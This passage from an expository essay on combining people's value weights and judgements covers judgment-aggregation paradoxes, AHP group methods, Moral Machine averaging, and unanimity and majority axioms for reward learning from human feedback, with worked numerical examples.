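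The Catholic and the communist can pass both tests, since they may agree completely about what the health plan would do. A town could reasonably treat an agreement like theirs as binding, and treat one like the historian and the trader's as a reason to find out more about the likely effects. But as Metschl points out, the information that would settle a disagreement is often unavailable when the decision is due.

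In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to designing AI systems to satisfy people's combined preferences, partly because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each system's role. This emphasizes reasons more than counting preferences does, but people can accept the same standard for different reasons, as the Catholic and the communist do.

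### No separate method can keep every unanimous verdict

The reversal in the market square example isn't a peculiarity of averaging. Suppose a method for combining personal value systems meets four conditions:

1. The group's weights depend only on the members' weights.
2. The group's value judgements depend only on the members' value judgements.
3. If two members exchange weights, the group's weights stay the same.
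4. If all members approve of an action, so does the group, and if all disapprove, so does the group.

No such method exists. To prove it, let the historian and the trader exchange weights but keep their judgements of closing the square.

| | Heritage, trade: weights | Heritage, trade: judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian, before | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, −1 | 0.26 |
| Trader, before | 0.1, 0.9 | −1, 0.4 | 0.26 |
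| Historian, after | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, −1 | −0.86 |
| Trader, after | 0.9, 0.1 | −1, 0.4 | −0.86 |

The group's weights are the same before and after the exchange by the third condition, and its judgements are the same by the second. Its score for closing the square is therefore also the same. But the fourth condition requires that score to be positive before the exchange and negative after it, which is impossible.

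The proof does not depend on *p* or on the use of medians or means, so changing the formulas for the two separate steps cannot avoid its conclusion. It rules out the two-step method of Lera-Leri and colleagues for groups that insist on unanimity and give their members equal influence.

This minor result is related to a theorem about probabilities and utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider a group whose probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities and whose utilities depend only on its members' utilities. They require the group to adopt any probabilities that all its members share, and the procedure to respect unanimous choices. They don't require the procedure to treat members alike. They prove that the group must take its beliefs from a single member, a dictator.

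Metschl gives an example with averages. Alice thinks the first of two possible states has a probability of 0.2, and Bob thinks 0.7.

| | Probability of first state | Option *x*: utility in each state | Option *y*: utility in each state | Expected utility of *x* | Expected utility of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.20 | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.40 | 5.00 |
| Bob | 0.70 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.10 | 6.90 |
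| **Averaged separately** | 0.45 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.00 | 4.45 |

Both prefer *y*, and their averaged beliefs and utilities favour *x*.

The fit with value systems is close, though not exact, when people have personal judgements. Probabilities, like value weights, are non-negative and sum to 1. An expected utility is the sum of each state's probability times the utility of the outcome in that state, just as an action judgement is the sum of each value's weight times the judgement of the action under that value. But in the standard theory an outcome has the same utility in every state, while an action's judgement under heritage need not be related to its judgement under trade. The impossibility disappears if everyone shares the same judgements, because the mean weights then meet all four conditions.

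Groups that can't assume shared judgements have to give up a condition. A group that uses the weighted judgements that rescued the market square plan gives up the second condition, because those judgements also depend on the weights. After the exchange, the weighted judgements fall to −0.86 under both values, so the group agrees with its members both times.

Gilboa and colleagues weaken the fourth condition instead. They require the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter for the options. The group's utilities and probabilities must then both be linear combinations of the members' own, and no dictator is needed. But agreement about beliefs doesn't always remove the conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) concerns people who are too unsure to settle on one probability, so each keeps a set of them. Even if they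 all have the same set, a version of the unanimity condition can be incompatible with respecting everyone's tastes.

### Three judges and a verdict

Legal theorists found a similar conflict in courts. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) illustrates it with a claim for breach of contract. The plaintiff should win if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Who should win? |
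|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | No | Defendant |
| Second judge | No | Yes | Defendant |
| Third judge | Yes | Yes | Plaintiff |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | **Defendant** |

If the court votes on the premises and applies the law to the results, the plaintiff wins. If it votes on the conclusion, the defendant wins, but the court has no consistent reasons to publish, because a majority accepts each part of the plaintiff's case. This is the discursive dilemma, also known as the doctrinal paradox, which Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986.

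So far, voting on the premises has overturned only a majority verdict. Nehring adds a third premise and shows that such a vote can also overturn a unanimous one. Damages are due if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each of three judges rejects a different premise, so all three would refuse damages. But each premise still has a two-to-one majority, so the court awards damages if it votes on the premises.

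A court can prevent this reversal by requiring more than two thirds of the judges to accept each premise. Fewer than a third then reject any given premise, so at least one judge accepts all three and supports damages. But for slightly more complicated rules, no threshold prevents a reversal.

Suppose a building gets permission if it meets at least two of four criteria, and six officials vote on each criterion. In one case, three officials accept only the first criterion and three accept only the second. All six would refuse permission, but if three votes are enough to accept a criterion, the panel accepts both and grants it. In another case, all six accept the fourth criterion, and two also accept the first, another two the second, and the last two the third. All six would grant permission, but if a criterion needs three or more votes, the panel accepts only the fourth and refuses. Every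 threshold therefore overturns a unanimous verdict in at least one of these cases. Nehring proves more generally that if there are four or more criteria and a decision requires a fixed number of them, more than one but fewer than all, then every method that settles each criterion separately either overturns some unanimous verdict or makes one person a dictator.

Judgment aggregation, the research field that grew out of these cases, studies yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions, so its results apply only partly to value systems. A legal premise can be essential, whereas no value has a veto in a weighted sum. The judges also all apply the same law, while a group with shared judgements and different weights is more like a court whose members agree on the facts but disagree about what the law requires.

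Using numbers can also remove the problem. Suppose each of Nehring's three premises has a weight of 1/3, and "yes" counts as 0.2 and "no" as −1, so that a claim gets a positive score only if all three answers are "yes". Each judge's score for damages is (0.2 + 0.2 − 1)/3 = −0.2. Combining the answers at *p* = 1 takes the median for each premise, which is 0.2, so damages score 0.2 and the court awards them. At *p* = 2 the mean for each premise is −0.2, so the court refuses damages, as all its members do. A majority vote gives the same result as the median here, and the mean avoids the reversal because all the judges use the same weights.

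Voting on the conclusion resembles judgement-based aggregation, except that the latter then finds weights that fit the verdicts. Nehring discusses a rule that does something comparable by picking the consistent set of answers whose least popular answer has the most support. The rule always preserves unanimity, but it can have odd effects on the reasons.

In Nehring's example, seven judges decide a claim that requires both duty and negligence. At first four of them deny the duty and four accept the negligence, so the court finds that the defendant was negligent but owed no duty. Two judges then change their minds and accept the duty, which now has five votes. Only two judges accept both premises, so five still refuse damages. To stay consistent, the rule drops the answer with the narrowest majority, and the court now finds that there was no negligence, although no judge has changed position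 on it. Nehring calls the new finding a "post-hoc rationalization" of the verdict. The same complaint applies to consensus weights that match the group's scores but don't reflect any agent's priorities.

Treating members fairly can also conflict with respecting their unanimous judgements. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, define a rule that makes people's distances from the outcome as equal as possible. One of their examples has two premises and a conclusion that requires both. One agent accepts all three statements, and the other accepts only the second premise. An outcome that accepts only the first premise differs from each agent on two answers, so the distances are equal, but it rejects the second premise, the only statement on which the agents agree.

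### Judgements and priorities in the analytic hierarchy process

Researchers in business and engineering had a similar argument in the 1990s about the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method developed by Thomas Saaty. Users compare criteria in pairs, usually on a scale from 1 to 9, and then compare the options in pairs under each criterion. The method turns these comparisons into weights for the criteria and a final priority for each option.

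A group can combine its members' pairwise comparisons and calculate one set of priorities from the result, or let each member calculate priorities and combine those. In this literature, the first method is called "aggregating individual judgements". The name is confusing because the method combines inputs, so it resembles combining weights and value judgements separately. The second method, "aggregating individual priorities", is closer to judgement-based aggregation because both combine final results.

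Groups usually combine comparisons with the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. It has the advantage of preserving reciprocals, so if heritage is three times as important as trade to the group, trade is a third as important as heritage. In *Group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP* (1994), Ramanathan and Ganesh tested the usual methods against conditions from voting theory and found that the geometric mean can violate unanimity, unlike a weighted arithmetic mean of the members' final priorities.

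In the market square example, suppose the historian considers heritage nine times as important as trade. He thinks closing the square is twice as good for heritage as leaving it open, but only a ninth as good for trade. The trader makes the same comparisons with heritage and trade swapped. Each of them gives closure a priority of 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61, so both support it. Taking the geometric means of their comparisons makes the two criteria equally important, and makes closure √(2 × 1/9) = 0.47 times as good as leaving the square open under both. The priority of closure falls to 0.32, so the group leaves the square open to cars.

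Forman and Peniwati replied in *Aggregating individual judgments and priorities with the analytic hierarchy process* (1998) that the right method depends on whether the group acts as a unit or as separate individuals. If the members merge their preferences to act as a unit, they should combine their comparisons. The group then behaves like a new individual and is no longer bound by what its members would have chosen separately. If the members act separately, each with their own interests, they should combine their final priorities, and unanimity matters. Nehring later drew much the same distinction between shared responsibility and shared self-interest.

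The reply is reasonable for the market square, where the historian and the trader contradict each other. It is weaker when members share their value judgements, because the geometric mean can still reverse a unanimous verdict. Suppose two people's weights for three values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The geometric means, rescaled to sum to 1, are about 0.425, 0.425 and 0.15. An action that scores 0.15 on each of the first two values and −1 on the third scores 0.035 overall under each person's weights and about −0.023 under the group's. The two people disagree only about how to weight the first two values, on which the action scores the same, and both give the third a weight of 0.1. The group rejects the action only because rescaling raised that weight to 0.15, and the group's acting as a unit doesn't justify the increase.

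## Adding up scores or counting votes

How strongly each person prefers an action matters only when people disagree. The group then has to decide whether a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. Choosing between combining value weights and combining judgements doesn't settle this, because even when both methods give the same answer, a vote can reverse it.

Suppose three residents disagree about an empty plot of land. A wood would score 1 on nature and 0 on jobs, and a workshop would score 0 on nature and 1 on jobs. The residents' weights for nature are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90.

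| | Wood | Workshop | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 0.45 | 0.55 | Workshop |
| Second resident | 0.45 | 0.55 | Workshop |
| Third resident | 0.90 | 0.10 | Wood |
| **Mean (*p* = 2)** | 0.60 | 0.40 | **Wood** |
| **Median (*p* = 1)** | 0.45 | 0.55 | **Workshop** |

With only two values, both methods lead the group to plant a wood at *p* = 2, although two of the three residents voted against it, and to build the workshop at *p* = 1.

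With two values, shared judgements and an odd number of agents, *p* = 1 ranks every pair of actions as the majority does. An agent's preference between two actions depends only on whether its first weight is above or below some threshold, and the median agent is always on the same side as the majority.

With three or more values, *p* = 1 can go against a majority. Suppose three agents each care about a different value. They score a library at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and a swimming pool at 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The first two agents prefer the library, but the median scores are 0.2 for the library and 0.5 for the pool. Consensus weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 produce those medians, so judgement-based aggregation favours the pool. The median of each action's scores shows whether most people approve of that action, but not which of two actions most people prefer.

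### Comparing strength of preference

The mean favours the wood because the third resident prefers it by 0.80, while the other two prefer the workshop by only 0.10 each. This assumes that a tenth of a point means the same for everyone whose weights sum to 1, but other common scales are just as defensible. If each resident's favourite option scored 1 and least favourite scored 0, the wood would score 0, 0 and 1. Its mean would be 1/3 and the workshop's 2/3, so the mean would agree with the vote. Both scales treat the residents equally, but in different senses.

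Adding up scores requires a common scale. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives the example of a single voter whose enormous score for one candidate outweighs everyone else's preference for another. Rescaling each voter's list of weights prevents this.

A vote avoids comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences, but it treats the first resident's near-indifference like the third's firm preference. Small errors can also change the result when people are nearly indifferent. If a survey had put the first resident's weight at 0.51 instead of 0.45, the wood would have won the vote, while the mean weight would have risen by only 0.02.

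Rankings contain some information about the strength of preferences, but that information depends on which other options are available. A Borda count over four options gives 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. Suppose the residents also consider two smaller woods, which score 0.8 and 0.6 on nature and both score 0 on jobs. The first two residents rank the workshop first and the large wood second. The third ranks all three woods above the workshop. The large wood gets 7 points and the workshop 6, although the workshop would win a Borda count between just those two. Nobody prefers a smaller wood to the large one, but the extra options make the third resident's objection to the workshop count for more.

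The workshop is still the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other options. As *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes, scoring rules such as Borda don't always choose the Condorcet winner.

### Majorities that no weights can reproduce

With three values, majority preferences can also form a cycle. In the next example, a clinic scores 1 on health, a theatre 1 on culture and a park 1 on nature, and each scores 0 on the other two values. A community centre scores 1/3 on all three.

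| | Clinic | Theatre | Park | Community centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Second agent | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Third agent | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Two of the three agents prefer the clinic to the theatre, two prefer the theatre to the park, and two prefer the park to the clinic. No set of weights can reproduce these three majorities, because the clinic would have to score higher than the theatre, the theatre higher than the park, and the park higher than the clinic.

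The community centre beats each of the other projects by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. But whatever the weights are, its score is the average of the other three scores, so it can never be higher than all of them. A group that votes would choose the centre, but no consensus value system could rank it alone in first place. The mean weights give all four projects a score of 1/3.

A group that wants to follow majorities may therefore have no single set of weights that explains its decisions. To have one, it would have to overrule some majorities.

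### Averaging a million moral models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues combined both approaches in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They used data from Moral Machine, a website where people choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car. The outcomes differ in features such as the number, age and species of the victims. The dataset had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.

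The system first learns a model of each person's preferences, which scores an outcome by multiplying its features by that person's weights. It then combines these models into a single model of society. For each new dilemma, it uses the combined model to predict how people would rank the options and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

The researchers proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the models they consider, where an option's appeal varies randomly around an underlying score. The option with the highest underlying score is always at least tied for first place under plurality, Borda, Copeland and many other rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended this approach to a majority-based definition of a better option and found that this definition led to the same choices.

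But the system votes only after averaging the weights in people's models, which removes the main disagreements. We can see the effect by multiplying the scores of the wood and the workshop by ten. In the model that Noothigattu and colleagues implemented, larger scores mean more consistent choices. The first two residents would each choose the workshop about 84% of the time, and the third would almost always choose the wood, so the wood would get about 44% of the votes. The averaged model gives the wood a lead of 2 and predicts that the wood would get about 98%. Any reasonable voting rule applied to those predictions will choose the wood, even though most of the residents' actual votes would go to the workshop.

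The models of individual people were also uncertain. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that 13 comparisons per person are too few for an accurate model, so its own experiment used one model per country and treated the countries as voters.

### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied averaging in a population of two groups, where members of each group had identical preferences. They asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. They represented each group's weights as a vector of length 1 and assumed that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction.

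If the minority's share of the population is *α* and the angle between the two arrows is *φ*, the average points away from the majority's arrow by an angle *ψ*, where

$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

The minority wins a fraction *ψ/φ* of the disputes. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
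| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more. Value weights can't be negative, so two arrows of value weights are never more than 90° apart. In this model, a 30% minority would therefore win at least 26% of disputes about values. That is close to its share, whereas it would win none under separate majority votes.

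Strategic reporting makes things much worse for the minority. Because the majority has more influence, it can always choose a report that gives the average the direction it wants. Feffer and his co-authors show that if the two groups reach a stable pair of reports, the majority wins every dispute. In some cases no stable pair exists.

This result assumes that each group acts as a single player, which is hard for a million strangers. It also allows negative weights, which let the majority cancel out the minority's report. With value weights, the majority has less room to do this. For example, if a 30% minority gives a value no weight, the majority can't push that value's mean weight above 0.70.

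The researchers also discuss an alternative: choosing a person at random for each decision and following that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, and a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes on average. But the person chosen might have very unusual views, and few cities would want to explain that a decision came from a lottery.

### Linear social choice

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) starts from rankings instead of scores. Each voter ranks some options according to private weights on their features, and a rule takes only the rankings as input. The group's ranking must also come from a single set of weights, which lets the group rank options nobody has seen yet. The paper calls this linear social choice. It resembles judgement-based aggregation with shared judgements, except that weights can be negative and the rankings don't show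 how strong anybody's preferences are.

They test rules against two requirements, unanimity over actions and pairwise majority consistency. The second means that if some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the rule must return that ranking.

The usual way of learning a reward for a chatbot fails both. For every voter who prefers *a* to *b*, it adds a penalty of

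$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,r(b)-r(a)}\right)$$

where *r* is the reward, and it chooses the weights with the smallest total penalty. Ge and colleagues prove that this rule, and a broad family of similar ones, can rank an option below another that every voter considers worse. The next table is a simplified version of their example. Two thirds of the voters have weights of 1 and 3 on the two features, and one third have weights of −1 and 0.

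| Option | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the learned weights, about 0.34 and 0.19, rank C above D. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and the options in those pairs differ much more in their features, so those pairs largely determine the weights. C and D are so alike that putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the penalty.

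Penalising disagreement with majorities, instead of with individual voters, achieves majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate unanimity. When no weights can reproduce all the majorities, the rule has to overrule some of them, and these may include unanimous ones because the direction of a majority doesn't show its size.

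They also found a rule that meets both requirements. It gives each option a point for every other option it beats by a majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring remaining option that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. In the earlier example, the community centre has the most points but can't come first, so one of the other three projects does and the centre comes second. The rule follows the majorities as closely as the weights allow, but it ignores how large each majority is.

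### Better formulas or better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a more flexible reward does not always fix the usual method. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and for some small neural networks. In the polynomial example, two thirds of the voters care only about having more of the first feature and one third only about having more of the second, yet the best-fitting reward is close to *minus* the sum of the two features.

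They suggest treating principles such as helpfulness and honesty as the voters. Unanimity then requires a higher reward for any answer that is better under every principle. A value system always meets this requirement, because its weights can't be negative and at least one must be positive. The failure comes from learning an overall formula from choices without restricting its weights in this way.

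Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward can satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction equally and the differences between options are all the same size. Majority consistency can still fail. Few real datasets are this balanced, but a developer could choose or reweight comparisons to make a dataset more balanced.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and add a small correction to the weighted sum that gives each option's reward. Large enough corrections can make the rewards match any ranking. Where majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but never a unanimous preference. It then looks for weights that need little correction and reverse few preferences when the corrections are removed. The second aim matters because an unseen option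 has no correction.

They tested the method on a dataset in which groups of five people had each ranked four statements written by a language model. The table shows how many preferences the weights alone reversed in a sample of 500 questions.

| | Usual method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences reversed | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences reversed | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All preferences reversed | 17.51% | 1.39% |

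The improvement is large, but the researchers counted reversals among the same preferences they had used to find the weights. With 768 features and 2,000 statements, the method has a lot of freedom to fit those preferences. The figures therefore show that there exist weights matching nearly all the majorities, but not that these weights would predict majorities on new questions.

### Learning several value systems from choices

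Holgado-Sánchez and his co-authors also work from pairwise choices, but they let a society have more than one value system. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* looks for a shared meaning of each value, a small number of sets of weights, and an assignment of each person to one of those sets. The algorithm puts each person in the group whose weights best reproduce that person's choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its new members, and repeats. It also makes occasional random changes to avoid settling too early on a poor solution.

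The search balances representativeness (the average share of a person's choices that the group's value system reproduces) against conciseness, the share of choices on which the two most similar value systems disagree. The algorithm aims for a high value of

$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1-\text{representativeness}}$$

Representativeness counts votes, since reversing a close call lowers it as much as reversing a strong preference. For the wood and the workshop, the mean weights have a representativeness of 1/3 and the median weights have 2/3. Splitting the residents into two groups, with the first two in one and the third in the other, would raise it to 1.

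The researchers applied the method to 388 Swiss train passengers, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. They assumed that three values mattered: saving time, saving money and comfort. A single value system reproduced 80.7% of the choices, two reproduced 81.5%, and three reproduced 84.5%. They preferred three groups, whose average results over ten runs are shown here.

| Passengers | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices reproduced |
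|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The conciseness was 0.43, so any two of these value systems disagree on a large share of the choices. The groups also fit passengers' reasons for travelling, although the algorithm had no information about those reasons. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time, compared with 9% of all passengers, and people on shopping trips were about twice as common in the group that cared most about cost.

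The gain from using three groups is modest, though, at about a third of a choice out of each person's nine choices, and allowing more groups almost always improves the fit.

The single value system put practically all its weight on comfort. The researchers suspect this happened because they had left the meaning of comfort partly open. If one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, the algorithm could treat either one as more comfortable. This was the case for 28% of the choices, so the weight on comfort may also reflect other reasons for choosing a route.

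They also dropped the three values and fitted one flexible formula to everybody's choices. It reproduced 96.4% of them, more than the three value systems did, but its components no longer matched the meanings of time, cost and comfort. The formula may have memorised some of the choices, but the result may also mean that part of the apparent disagreement between passengers comes from forcing their choices into a weighted sum.

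*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to sequences of actions and tests it on comparisons the algorithm wasn't trained on. One test simulated 15 firefighters, with five value systems between them, who balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs.

| Method | Groups | Representativeness | Conciseness | Largest loss of utility |
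|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 2 | 0.915 | 0.163 | 46.7 |
| Existing algorithm, adapted | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.067 | 1.2 |
| New method | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.049 | 0.2 |

The last column measures how far the behaviour learned for the groups could fall short of the best possible behaviour. The earlier method reproduced 91.5% of the comparisons, nearly as many as the adapted algorithm, but a program that acted on its value systems behaved very badly. The earlier method had learned from a fixed set of comparisons and gave misleading scores to behaviour outside that set. The new method avoids this by repeatedly asking the agents to compare examples of the program's current behaviour. It still sometimes learned two value systems that ranked the examples differently but led to the same behaviour.
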